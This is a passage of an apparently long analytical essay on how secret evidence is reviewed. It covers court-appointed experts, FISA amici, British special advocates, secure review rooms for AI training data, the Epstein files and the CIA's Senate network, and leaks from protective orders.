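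The expert's neutrality can disadvantage the party the expert disagrees with, because a jury may give extra weight to a witness the judge chose, and the judge may tell the jury about the appointment. Cross-examination is also much harder for a party that cannot see the material the expert studied, so the procedure works best if that party's outside lawyers and experts can see it.

Judges have appointed both neutral experts and special masters in technology cases. In *Oracle v. Google*, a dispute over the use of Java code in Android phones, Judge William Alsup appointed an economist, James Kearl, because the parties' estimates of damages were far apart. In *Waymo v. Uber*, a dispute over trade secrets about self-driving cars, Alsup appointed a lawyer, John Cooper, as special master to manage the exchange of evidence.

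Shortly before the Waymo trial, federal prosecutors told Alsup about a letter in which a lawyer for a former Uber employee accused the company of stealing trade secrets and hiding evidence. Uber had not given the letter to Waymo. Cooper, the master, concluded that it should have, and Alsup postponed the trial. Cooper could make that judgment only after someone outside the lawsuit had revealed that the letter existed.

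A standing group of technical experts may find more. When the government settled its antitrust case against Microsoft in the early 2000s, the court's judgment set up a three-person committee with access to the company's source code. The government plaintiffs picked one member, Microsoft picked another, and those two picked the third. The committee could investigate complaints, but no one could use its findings as evidence in court. In 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered a technical committee in the Google search antitrust case, with artificial intelligence among its fields of expertise.

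The Microsoft arrangement let each side help choose the examiners, which should make it easier for a company to open its code. The ban on using the findings made cooperation easier still, but it meant a judge could not rely on what the best-informed people had discovered. A Rule 706 expert is more useful to a court trying to resolve a factual dispute.

In the New York copyright cases against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang already does much of what a discovery master would do, which saves the parties a master's fees. But this arrangement does not give the court its own programmer, and a magistrate judge or a lawyer serving as master may have to rely on the parties' experts to explain what a model does.

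### Advisers to the surveillance court

The chief justice selects the eleven judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers government requests to spy on people for foreign intelligence. The court usually hears only from the government. The target does not know about the case and has no lawyer in it. If prosecutors later use the evidence, the defendant receives notice and can ask a trial judge to exclude it, but most targets never learn of the surveillance.

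In 2015 Congress created a role for outside advisers, called amici curiae (friends of the court). The surveillance court and the court that hears its appeals must keep a list of at least five. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)*, a court must appoint an adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The adviser helps the court and does not represent the target of the surveillance.

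The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists lawyers, a law professor and several technologists, including a digital forensics specialist. A judge on the court can therefore get an independent explanation of how a system works as well as legal arguments.

A court-appointed adviser sees only what the court considers relevant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (February 2016) named Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer in private practice, and listed the materials he could read. The case concerned whether the government could use a tool for recording dialed phone numbers to collect digits entered after a call connects, which can include bank account numbers. The court ruled for the government, but the government first had to answer opposing arguments from a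 lawyer.

In April 2024, Congress changed the system through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. Many of the changes concerned Section 702, which allowed intelligence agencies to collect from American companies the communications of foreigners abroad. The court reviewed the government's rules for the whole program, generally once a year, but did not approve individual targets.

The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the courts now had to appoint an adviser for each of these reviews, unless they found that doing so was inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. The adviser had to know about civil liberties and intelligence collection, as far as practicable. The court then had up to 60 days to rule, unless extraordinary circumstances justified more time.

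The new rule soon had some effect. The government submitted revised rules on July 19, 2024. Four days later, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the court found that they raised new or significant legal questions and appointed advisers to address them.

Applications to spy on a particular American get a separate check. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1803*, the presiding judge must name at least one lawyer to analyze these applications in writing, point out weaknesses in the evidence and recommend what the court should do. This review comes closer to testing the government's facts than advice on a legal question does.

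The 2024 act also let some members of Congress attend the surveillance courts' proceedings: the four party leaders, and the chair and senior minority member of each chamber's intelligence and judiciary committees. Each may send up to two aides, under procedures the attorney general sets after consulting the director of national intelligence. Those who attend can watch a court examine evidence that the target will never see, but they have no power to challenge what the government tells the judge.

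Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told Congress that the 2024 act had weakened the advisers by limiting the issues they may address and by requiring intelligence experience, which favored former government employees. In a 2025 coalition letter, the Brennan Center complained that advisers still could not get all the important documents or attend all the important proceedings. Intelligence experience is useful for checking technical claims, but advisers who are mostly former officials may share the government's assumptions.

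Lee (2024), a Republican senator from Utah, wanted to give the advisers a larger role. He cited the Justice Department inspector general's report on Crossfire Hurricane, the FBI's investigation of links between Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. The report found serious errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to spy on Carter Page, a former campaign adviser. Lee noted that 77 senators had voted for the proposal in 2020. The Senate did not adopt it in 2024.

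An adviser might have questioned the Page applications more closely than a busy judge could, but could not easily have discovered what the government left out without seeing the FBI's underlying files. The complaint about access to documents therefore seems more important than the one about how often courts appoint advisers.

Advisers also cannot appeal. If the surveillance court approves something unlawful, the government has no reason to appeal, and no one else taking part in the case can. The Congressional Research Service doubts that Congress could simply give advisers that power, because people who appeal must normally have suffered an injury themselves, and advisers have not.

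The future of the 2024 rule is uncertain. Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection can continue under an approval of up to a year that the court reportedly gave in March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The advisers remain because a different part of the surveillance law created them, but unless Congress restores Section 702, they will have no new annual government rules to review. As of November 18, Congress had not settled whether to renew it through the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net.

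### British special advocates

Before 1997, a foreigner facing deportation from Britain on national security grounds could not see the evidence or have a lawyer at the hearing. A panel of three advisers looked at the case in private and made a recommendation that the home secretary could ignore. In *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was not an adequate review.

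Parliament responded by creating a special immigration court that uses special advocates. These are security-cleared lawyers who represent the interests of someone barred from seeing secret evidence. The attorney general, the government's senior law officer, appoints them. The person can say which of the available advocates they prefer, but they do not become the advocate's client. They still have an ordinary lawyer for the open part of the case.

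A special advocate has two jobs. The first is to argue that the government is keeping too much secret. The second is to challenge the secret evidence in closed hearings, for example by questioning an intelligence officer about an unreliable source.

The person and the special advocate can talk freely until the advocate receives the secret material. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the person or take instructions. The person can still send written messages through their ordinary lawyer, but the advocate may only acknowledge them. This restriction exists because even an innocent question might reveal a source. If the advocate asked whether the person had visited a certain apartment on May 3, the person might work out who else was there.

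An advocate can ask the court for permission to put a question to the excluded party, but the government learns of the request and can object. Advocates have had good reason not to ask, because the government could tell from the question which part of its case they doubted. By contrast, an American defense lawyer who may not share a secret document with the client can still meet the client and discuss everything else.

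The main test came from control orders, which let the home secretary, without a criminal trial, subject terrorism suspects to curfews, electronic tagging and limits on visitors. Three men, known as AF, AN and AE, challenged theirs. The government's case relied heavily on secret evidence, and the men had learned little about what they were accused of doing.

In June 2009, nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled unanimously for the men under control orders in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. AF (No 3)*. Lord Phillips wrote that people under these orders must know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions about them. The government could still withhold its sources and the details of its evidence. But the hearing would be unfair if the government disclosed only general assertions and relied decisively on secret evidence, however strong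 the secret case was and however good the special advocate.

The Lords were following a Strasbourg judgment from four months earlier. Lord Hoffmann thought that judgment was wrong and agreed only because Britain was bound to follow it. He saw no point in requiring more disclosure when a judge who had seen everything was confident that it would make no difference. Lord Phillips answered that a judge can rarely be sure of this without hearing from the person, because evidence that looks conclusive sometimes has an innocent explanation.

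Lord Phillips had the better argument. Suppose the secret file places someone at a meeting in Birmingham on a day that person spent in a hospital in Leeds. A special advocate can question the source's record without ever finding the hospital receipt, but the person may be able to produce it within an afternoon if told the alleged place and date.

After the ruling, the home secretary revoked the orders against AF and AE rather than disclose more. The minimum disclosure required by *AF (No 3)* therefore works somewhat like the final step of the American act, in that the government can keep its evidence secret but may have to give up the action it wanted to use that evidence to support.

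The rule does not apply in every case. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court decided that an immigration officer suing over the loss of a security clearance had no right to the same minimum disclosure, because the officer's liberty was not at stake. Under a similar system, a congressional aide who lost a clearance might therefore have a special advocate and still never learn why.

Canada also uses special advocates in security cases about deportation. Its Supreme Court struck down an earlier system in 2007 because nobody challenged the secret evidence on behalf of the person facing deportation, and Parliament added the advocates the next year. The judge appoints the advocate after hearing from both sides, giving particular weight to the person's preference. This is better than having the attorney general choose, as Britain does, because the attorney general belongs to the government that brings the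 case.

### Is the alternative no review at all?

Critics of secret evidence argue that a hearing is unfair if the person who knows the most about the facts cannot respond to the evidence. When the British government proposed extending closed hearings to ordinary civil lawsuits, most special advocates publicly opposed the plan and called such hearings inherently unfair. They also said that in practice they could rarely call their own witnesses. Their opinion deserves particular weight because they had taken part in closed hearings and stood to get more work from the proposal.

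Supporters reply that without such a hearing there may be no review. In American civil cases, the government can invoke the state-secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court entirely. Reagan gives examples of what can follow. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), military contractors and the government disputed about $2.55 billion after a stealth aircraft was canceled. The Supreme Court concluded that judges could not resolve the central dispute without exposing secrets, and it awarded neither side any money. Other courts dismissed lawsuits by people who alleged that the CIA had arranged their abduction and torture.

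Sometimes not even the judge examines the evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds*, the widows of three civilians who died in a 1948 bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described an engine fire and maintenance failures, and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment on board. A cleared lawyer or a neutral expert could have read it and told the Court this within a day.

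In 2010 the British government paid to settle claims by former Guantanamo prisoners who accused it of complicity in their mistreatment. The government said it could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The next year the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not hold closed civil trials unless Parliament authorized them. Parliament did so in the Justice and Security Act 2013, despite the advocates' opposition. The government can now defend itself against such claims with evidence that the claimants never see.

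The reply is convincing for the surveillance court, because a wiretap is unlikely to reveal much once its target knows about it. It is also fairly convincing when someone sues the government and would otherwise lose automatically. It is weakest when the government starts the case, because the government can always disclose more or withdraw, as it did with AF. An AI developer that sues a critic and relies on secret tests of its own model would be in the same position. A judge could reasonably tell the company to let the other side's expert examine the tests or to make its case without them.

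## How do secure review rooms work, and who watches the people inside?

Some owners of secret material refuse to let copies leave, even for readers with a court order or a clearance. Those readers must view it in a secure review room. The owner usually chooses the room and supplies the computers and staff. This keeps the material safe, but it also lets the owner learn what the readers are looking for.

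Microsoft agreed to a secure review room in 2025 so that newspapers could inspect data used to train OpenAI's models. The Justice Department opened one in February 2026 for members of Congress who wanted to read its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. From 2009 the CIA ran one for Senate staff who were investigating the agency. Both the Justice Department and the CIA looked at what the people examining them had been doing in the rooms.

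### Two rooms compared

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re* (2025) gives the terms Microsoft negotiated with The New York Times, the Daily News and other publishers. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang approved them on March 20, 2025. The Washington Times (2026) describes the letter in which the Justice Department set its own terms for all 535 members of Congress. The table also draws on Axios' *Why Congress gets to see unredacted Epstein files* and on lawmakers' accounts of their visits.

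| | Microsoft's training data | The Epstein files |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A secure site that Microsoft chooses | A Justice Department annex |
| Hours | 8:30 to 5:00 on business days; automated searches around the clock on request | 9:00 to 6:00 on weekdays |
| Notice | Five days | 24 hours |
| Equipment | A secured laptop with search tools | Four department computers |
| Notes | Typed on a separate computer; readers take them away | Handwritten on department paper |
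| Copies | On request; Microsoft has seven business days to produce them or object | No electronic copies |
| Who may enter | Lawyers and experts cleared for attorneys'-eyes-only material | Members of Congress, without staff |
| What the owner records | Names and times of entry and exit | Every search, under the member's own login |

### Inside Microsoft's room

The publishers wanted to see the data used to post-train OpenAI's models, or adjust them after their main training. Their lawyers must name each reader at least five business days before that person's first visit. Readers show identification and sign a log, as experts do in the Perplexity case, and leave phones, cameras and storage drives outside.

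A training set is too large to read page by page, so the protocol allows readers to use software. They can ask Microsoft to install tools they have licensed, normally with seven days' notice, and Microsoft may not unreasonably refuse. If readers give notice, Microsoft must also make a reasonable effort to keep the data available to their programs for several days and nights in a row. A publisher could then leave a program running to count how often its articles appear in the data.

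Readers may not copy the data into their notes, but they may write down file names, numbers of hits and match scores. American law generally protects work product, the material lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, from the other side. Under the protocol, the notes keep this protection even while they are temporarily stored on Microsoft's machine. At the end of the day, the readers copy the notes to a drive while Microsoft supervises. They may not encrypt or encode the notes.

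A reader who needs an excerpt for a court filing saves it in a folder called "Print Request", along with its exact location in the data. Microsoft can object that the request is excessive or has no proper purpose. The lawyers must discuss any objection within three business days, and if they cannot agree, the publishers can take the dispute to the judge.

Microsoft may watch the readers only from outside the room, and only to stop them from recording, copying or transmitting the data without permission. It must also provide an unmonitored room nearby with internet access, where the readers can discuss their findings.

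Microsoft still learns who the experts are, which tools they asked for and which excerpts they want to print. The excerpts matter least, because Microsoft would see most of them in court papers anyway. The larger gap is that the protocol limits visual monitoring but has no rule on whether the laptop may record searches. An express ban would have been safer, because if Microsoft kept such a record and its lawyers read it, the publishers could argue that it revealed their strategy and ask Wang to intervene.

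### The page in the attorney general's binder

In November 2025 Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which required the Justice Department to release its Epstein records with narrow exceptions, mainly to protect victims. Members of both parties thought the department had redacted too much, so the department let members of Congress read unredacted copies starting February 9, 2026. In a letter, the department said it was confident the review would demonstrate its good faith.

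Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, told NPR that the room was like "an oversized closet" with one or two department employees watching. She said in WLRN's *Rep. Nancy Mace says she wants Americans to know the truth* (2026) that a technician logged each member in under an individual identity.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, visited on February 10. The next day, Attorney General Pam Bondi testified before the House Judiciary Committee, on which Jayapal sits. Press photos showed a page in Bondi's binder headed "Jayapal Pramila Search History". *'Stop This Spying'* (Greene, 2026) reported that the page appeared to list several files with brief summaries. In NPR Illinois' *Rep. Pramila Jayapal talks about AG Pam Bondi's contentious DOJ oversight hearing* (2026), Jayapal confirmed that the searches were hers and said the page showed only the first part of a longer list.

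The department had told members it would "keep a log of the dates and times of all members' reviews". It had not mentioned searches, according to a letter to Bondi that House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026) posted on February 13. The letter came from Jayapal and the senior Democrats on the Judiciary and Oversight committees, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia.

In its defense, the Justice Department said it logged all searches on its systems "to protect against the release of victim information". It did not explain why Bondi had brought the list to the hearing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Speaker Johnson says he disapproves of Justice Department logging lawmaker searches*.

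Protecting victims makes some sense as a reason to keep a log. If a victim's name leaked from an uncensored file, the department would want to know who had opened that file. But it wouldn't need a list of everything Jayapal read to find out, and protecting victims gave Bondi no reason to have that list while Jayapal was questioning her.

Jayapal and Raskin suspected that the department had used the searches to predict Democrats' questions. They could not prove it, and the department has not publicly described how Bondi prepared. But someone put the list in the attorney general's papers within about a day of Jayapal's visit.

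Speaker Mike Johnson, usually a Trump ally, said of the logging of lawmakers' searches, "I don't think it's appropriate for anybody to be tracking that," though he was sure it was an oversight. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, was less sympathetic and pointed out that prosecutors under the special counsel Jack Smith had obtained Republican members' phone records, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats want investigation of Bondi’s ‘spying’ on lawmakers’ Epstein search history* (2026). Jordan had reason to object to that too, but it does not excuse the logging.

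Mace found the tracking "disturbing and intimidating" but said it would not stop her. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, said it made him want to search for outrageous things "just to stick it to them". Roy was probably joking, but a more cautious investigator might add decoy searches or avoid the most revealing ones. Either would waste scarce computer time, since the room has only four computers.

The three Democrats argued that the logging was also unconstitutional. They cited the Speech or Debate Clause, which had also protected Senator Gravel and an aide. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit applied the clause to an FBI search of a congressman's office, reasoning that what Congress looks at provides "clues as to what Congress is doing". The precedent helps the Democrats but does not settle the matter, because the FBI had searched papers in the congressman's own office, while Jayapal was using the department's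 computer to read its files. A court might find that she had accepted the department's terms, though the department would then have to explain why it had not disclosed all of them.

### Would it really take seven and a half years?

On March 19 the same three lawmakers wrote to Bondi again. They said she had failed to work with them on a new process, and they made five demands, set out in a letter from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026):

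1. Give members all the files, including about 3 million that the department had withheld.
2. Remove the redactions that remained in the department's own database.
3. Put a reasonable number of computers on Capitol grounds.
4. Admit selected staff from four House and Senate committees.
5. Stop monitoring, tracking or recording members' searches and communications.

They also estimated that checking the redactions on the available 3.5 million pages would take at least 7.5 years. The arithmetic is plausible. Four computers, each used for nine hours every weekday, allow about 9,400 hours of reading a year, or about 70,000 hours in 7.5 years. Reviewers would have to read roughly 50 pages an hour on each computer, or spend a little over a minute per page, to finish in that time.

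Quick readers, at 200 pages an hour, would finish in just under two years. But the estimate assumes that a member of Congress occupies every chair all day. Even if all 535 members shared the work equally, each would need about 130 hours in the room.

Members searched the files instead of reading everything. Mace's whole staff helped compile a spreadsheet of file names and subjects for her to take along, and she also searched for keywords. Searching is a sensible way to follow up a suspicion, but it cannot show whether the department redacted properly throughout. Somebody has to read a great many dull pages to check that, which is a job for aides. Twenty aides at twenty computers, working at the pace assumed for lawmakers, would finish in about 18 months. The third and fourth demands would therefore have made the most difference to the reading.

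Even with more desks, members inside the room could not have checked the department's reasons for leaving out documents. The Washington Times reported that the department had identified more than 6 million potentially relevant pages and released about 3.5 million. The department said the rest were duplicates, irrelevant, privileged, sealed by a court or otherwise protected.

Some of the files that members could open were still redacted. Friedman (2026), a House member who visited the room, complained to the department about fully redacted documents there. When Friedman asked about them, staff replied that this was "how the FBI sent them over". The members had to write to the department whose work they were checking. Microsoft's readers might face similar gaps, but they can ask Wang to order more disclosure.

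### What has changed since

Raskin asked the Justice Department's inspector general to investigate the tracking. On April 23 the inspector general's office announced an audit of the department's compliance with the Epstein act, according to Lowe (2026), in *Justice Department Epstein Files Compliance Audited by Watchdog*. The office's *Audit of the Department of Justice’s Compliance* says auditors will examine how the department found, redacted and released records, and how it handled problems after publication. It does not mention the logging of members' searches, but the office may add other issues and has promised a public report.

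There is no public sign that the department has agreed to stop logging, but the people involved have changed. Bondi has left office, and by July 2026 Todd Blanche, who had overseen the release of the files as her deputy, was acting attorney general, according to Public Citizen's *Todd Blanche & The Epstein Files* (2026). Democrats won the House in November, and Garcia is expected to chair the Oversight Committee, according to The Dispute Index's *House Oversight Epstein report* (2026). As chair, he could subpoena the search logs and the emails about who asked for them, instead of requesting an explanation by letter.

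A second Epstein bill would let Congress, survivors and state attorneys general demand the remaining documents (Bullis, 2026, *What's in the second Epstein files bill pushed by Massie and Khanna?*). In November a petition for a House floor vote on strengthening the original law passed the 218 signatures it needed, according to *Epstein survivors look to new Congress for accountability* (Miller, 2026). More documents would help, but members who had to read them on the department's computers would still need separate rules on logging.

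### The CIA's network for Senate investigators

The Senate Intelligence Committee had negotiated for the same kind of rules years earlier. In March 2009 it voted to investigate how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after the September 11 attacks. Committee staff would normally have read the CIA's documents in their own secure offices, but Leon Panetta, the CIA director, offered them a CIA-run site in northern Virginia instead.

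Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, described the terms in a speech to the Senate in March 2014. In an exchange of letters, the CIA had agreed to provide a stand-alone computer system, separate from its networks, with a drive for the committee. The only CIA staff who could access the committee's side were technicians, who could not share what they saw there with colleagues unless the committee allowed it.

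In some ways this arrangement was better than the Epstein room's. Cleared aides did the reading, and they had a search tool and a place to store their work. They needed both, because the CIA delivered more than 6 million pages without an index.

But the CIA still controlled the computers. In 2010 the aides noticed that some documents had disappeared. According to Feinstein, the CIA had cut off access to about 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 more in May. Agency staff first denied removing anything, then blamed technical contractors, then said the White House had ordered the removal. The White House denied this, and the CIA apologized.

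That year the aides also found drafts of an internal CIA review that Panetta had commissioned. Feinstein said the drafts acknowledged some of the wrongdoing her committee had found, even though the CIA later disputed parts of the committee's report. The aides took a printed portion back to a Senate safe. The CIA regarded the review as an internal document that the committee was not entitled to have. Feinstein defended moving the printed portion, partly on the grounds that the CIA had earlier destroyed videotapes of interrogations.

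In late 2013 the committee asked for the complete review. CIA officials wanted to know how the aides had obtained the drafts, so they searched the committee's side of the network. John Brennan, by then the CIA director, told Feinstein about the search in January 2014. A CIA lawyer also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the aides had committed a crime.

When Feinstein made the dispute public, Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked into Senate computers. The CIA's inspector general investigated and, in a summary published on July 31, 2014, found that five employees (two lawyers and three technicians) had improperly gained access to the committee's shared drives or caused others to do so. The inspector general also found that after Brennan ordered a halt, the CIA's security office still ran a keyword search of all the Democratic aides' emails on the network and read some of them.

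The inspector general also found that the criminal referral against the aides was based on inaccurate information, and that the three technicians had lacked candor in interviews. Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department did not open a criminal investigation of either side.

Nobody at the CIA was punished. Brennan set up an accountability board under Evan Bayh, a former Democratic senator, and in January 2015 it recommended no discipline. The board accepted that both sides had an informal understanding that the aides' work deserved protection, but found they had no common understanding of what either should do if the CIA suspected a security breach.

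The CIA had a real security concern, because if a fault in the system had let the aides reach one document they were not supposed to have, it might have exposed others. But the agency could have asked the committee, or the two sides could have chosen a neutral technician to examine the system. The inspector general is therefore more convincing than the board on whether the search was proper. The board helps explain how it happened. The letters covered routine situations, and when something unusual occurred, the people with the administrator passwords decided what the rules meant.

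### Who should keep the log?

An owner who lets outsiders read secrets has good reason to want a record of their visits. The least intrusive kind is a list of names and times, like the one Microsoft keeps. It helps the owner identify who was present when something went missing.

The Epstein files may justify a more detailed record. They contain victims' names, and a member could memorize one or write it down. A list of who opened each file would help narrow down who could have leaked a name. Search terms are much less useful for that, and they reveal much more about what the reader is looking for. A search that finds nothing gives the reader nothing to leak, but it can still show the files' owner whom the reader suspects. An AI developer that stores an investigator's prompts has even more information about the investigator's suspicions.

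A log also exposes less if people can search it only by document. After a leak, it is fair to check who had opened the file. Searching by reader can reveal what a legislator is investigating, and Bondi's page showed what Jayapal had been reading.

The parties therefore have to agree on the purpose of a log before anyone enters the room. A workable rule would let someone open it only after a specific suspected leak, require notice to the overseer, and bar the officials under investigation from seeing the results. The log would also need a deletion date. In February, the three Democrats asked Bondi how long the department kept the information. Members should have known that before their first visit.

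Such rules depend on someone being able to enforce them. Wang can punish Microsoft for breaking a court order. The CIA had accepted limits on sharing what its technicians saw, but the committee had no judge to enforce them, and the CIA decided for itself whether to discipline its staff. Between Congress and the executive, who physically holds the log therefore matters more than what the agreement says about its use.

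The owner will object that Congress might protect its own people if it kept the log. The objection is fair, because an aide's boss often chooses the penalty. Keeping the log in the House or Senate security office, away from both the member and the agency, would partly address this. After a leak, either office could check the log for a particular document and tell the agency whether any reader had opened it, without handing over the rest of the log. In a lawsuit, the court's security officer or a special master could do the same.

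This would work only if the agency could not keep a second log. The CIA's technicians could reach the committee's separate drive because they ran the system it was on. Congress would need its own technicians and preferably its own building, which is another reason to put the computers on Capitol grounds, as the lawmakers demanded.

Their fifth demand, that no one track searches at all, is reasonable for members. The Constitution protects what members say on the House floor, so even a perfect log could help only with leaks elsewhere. But aides would do most of the reading if the department admitted them, and it seems a fair condition of entry that Congress keep a log of the files they open.

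The log should also record the owner's actions. The Senate aides learned that documents had vanished only when they could no longer open them. With a list of every file the CIA delivered, changed or withdrew, and a copy of it in the committee's own safe, the aides would have found out about the removals in February 2010 instead of months later.

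## How have these controls failed, and what happened to those who broke them?

Controls on secret material have failed mainly when a vetted person betrayed the owner's trust, careless procedures led to leaks or losses, or an outsider got in. In the cases below, the known penalties range from nothing to two months in prison for one man and about $2 million in legal costs for a company and its law firm.

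### The Senate committee's security director

James Wolfe was the Senate Intelligence Committee's director of security from 1987 to 2017. He managed the classified material that the executive branch sent to the committee. In October 2017, during the committee's investigation of Russia and the Trump campaign, he told a reporter that he had served someone with a subpoena. He later lied to the FBI about the exchange, according to the Associated Press article *Ex-Senate staffer gets 2 months behind bars for lying to FBI*.

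While looking for the source of a leak of classified information, the FBI secretly obtained the emails and phone records of a reporter who covered the committee. A grand jury indicted Wolfe on three counts in June 2018, and he pleaded guilty to one that October. The only offense charged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. James A. Wolfe* (2018) is making false statements. Scripps News' *Former Senate Staffer Sentenced To Prison* wrongly described the indictment as one for disclosing classified information.

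Prosecutors asked for two years in prison, and Wolfe asked for community service. Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson gave him two months, followed by four months of supervised release with 20 hours of community service a month, according to Courthouse News' *Senator Staffer Gets 2 Months for Lying to FBI*. She also fined him $7,500. Prosecutors said he had "significantly endangered" national security, while senators on the committee urged leniency, Fox News reported.

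Wolfe admitted lying about his contacts with a reporter, but no court found that he had passed on a classified document, so the case is weaker evidence of a classified leak from Congress than it first appears. Prosecutors may have charged him with lying partly because they could prove it without discussing secrets at trial.

As the committee's security director, he was responsible for the record of classified material that the committee sent to other senators. If Congress kept the logs for a secure review room, as the lawmakers who read the Epstein files might prefer, it would need a second person to check on whoever kept them.

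### When the leaker is a member

A senator would be harder to prosecute than Wolfe. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. The Supreme Court has extended this protection to other legislative acts, such as voting, writing committee reports and questioning witnesses. A member cannot be prosecuted for reading a classified document aloud on the Senate floor, and prosecutors cannot use the speech as evidence of another crime.

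The Speech or Debate Clause does not cover everything a member of Congress does with a secret. The Supreme Court protected Senator Gravel's reading of the Pentagon Papers in a subcommittee, but not his arrangements to have a private company publish them. Handing a document to a reporter is not a legislative act either, and neither were Wolfe's conversations with reporters.

Even a leak that the Speech or Debate Clause doesn't protect can be difficult to prove. If a member of Congress learned a secret in a closed hearing and later told a journalist, prosecutors might need to prove what the member said or asked in the hearing to show where the secret came from, and the clause would keep that evidence out. The member's chamber can still impose a punishment, up to expulsion by a two-thirds vote, but this requires members to act against a colleague.

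### An expert who wanted the documents out

The protective order in the Zyprexa litigation failed because David Egilman, an approved reader, decided the public should see what he had read. Lawyers for patients suing Eli Lilly over the antipsychotic drug had hired him as an expert witness. He signed the order and received confidential company documents.

In 2006 Egilman called Alex Berenson, a New York Times reporter, who suggested that he contact James Gottstein, a lawyer in Alaska, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2010). Gottstein then subpoenaed the documents from Egilman. The appeals court later called the subpoenas a sham, according to FindLaw's summary of *Eli Lilly & Co. v. Gottstein* (2010), though a real subpoena from another case can be a lawful way to obtain such material. Gottstein sent copies to several people and testified that he wanted to make it impossible for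 Lilly to get them back.

The Times published articles based on the documents that December. Judge Jack Weinstein ordered Egilman and Gottstein to stop distributing the documents and return them but declined to restrain any news organization or website, according to FindLaw's *An Expert's Escapade, a Cautionary Tale*. Egilman agreed in 2007 to pay Lilly $100,000. Courthouse News' *Lawyer Barred From Releasing Zyprexa Info* reported that the appeals court upheld the order against Gottstein in 2010 and that the order covered more than 500,000 pages. Some of those pages had been public for more than three years by then.

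A legal commentator in FindLaw argued that Weinstein should never have sealed the documents, but that Egilman and his allies were still wrong because they ignored a procedure for challenging the secrecy in court. That seems right to me. A reader who finds evidence of danger needs a lawful way to get it to someone who can act, and the Zyprexa order provided one. Egilman never asked the judge to lift the secrecy. He would have faced a harder choice if he had asked and the judge had refused.

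### One missed redaction

Apple and Samsung spent years suing each other over smartphone patents. Samsung's damages expert, David Teece, wrote a report analyzing Apple's confidential licenses with other companies, including Nokia and Ericsson. Samsung's outside lawyers at Quinn Emanuel could read the terms, but employees at Samsung, which was negotiating with those companies itself, could not.

In March 2012 a junior associate at the firm, working late one night, failed to black out some of the terms. The firm put the report on a file-sharing site and emailed instructions for opening it to more than 90 Samsung employees. More than 200 unauthorized people eventually received it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (2014).

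The same associate noticed the mistake that December and told a senior associate and a partner. The senior associate asked one Samsung lawyer to delete the copy he had just received. Nobody dealt with the copies that had been circulating for nine months, and nobody told Apple or Nokia, although the protective order required immediate notice. Two weeks later the firm sent a corrected report, with an email chain that showed where to find the secret terms in the old one.

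Apple and Nokia learned of the leak from a remark in a negotiation. In June 2013, according to a Nokia executive's sworn statement, Samsung's Seungho Ahn recited the terms of Nokia's license with Apple and said that he had them from his lawyers and that "all information leaks." Ahn later said he had estimated the figure from public information and pretended to be more certain than he was. Nokia went to court on July 1. Quinn Emanuel confirmed the leak to Nokia on July 16, and Apple's lawyers did not hear from Samsung until August 1.

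Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal reviewed more than 20,000 pages in private, because Samsung claimed that the documents about the leak were confidential legal communications. He was not persuaded that Samsung had used the report in its negotiations. He did not punish the original slip, since lawyers on a case that size will make some mistakes. But he punished Samsung and the firm for letting the report spread, and the firm for keeping quiet about it. The firm's founder had described it in court as "650 lawyers wide and 1 lawyer deep," and Grewal thought that was the problem, because nobody had checked the associate's work.

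Apple and Nokia had proposed much heavier penalties, including a ten-year ban on the firm representing anyone against Nokia. Grewal instead ordered repayment of their legal costs, which came to $1,145,027.95 for Nokia and $893,825.77 for Apple, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Samsung's Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of Magistrate Judge* (2015). The parties were still fighting that year over which documents about the leak Nokia could read, and the dispute had generated nearly 1,000 docket entries.

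A penalty of about $2 million is not much to companies of this size, but I think Grewal was right to punish the failure to report, because that gives lawyers a reason to disclose missed redactions. Fining them for every missed redaction would give them more reason to hide their mistakes.

Enforcement also takes a lot of a judge's time. When the newspapers sought sanctions against OpenAI in July 2026, law professor Robin Feldman told The New York Times (in an article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer) that such a motion "makes the judge get down in the mud" with the parties.

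### The erased inspection machine

The CIA spied on its readers, but hosts can fail readers in other ways. In fall 2024, OpenAI gave the newspapers two virtual machines, software-based computers on which they could search its training data for their articles. eDiscovery Today (2024) reported that the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since November 1. On November 14, OpenAI engineers erased data on one of the machines.

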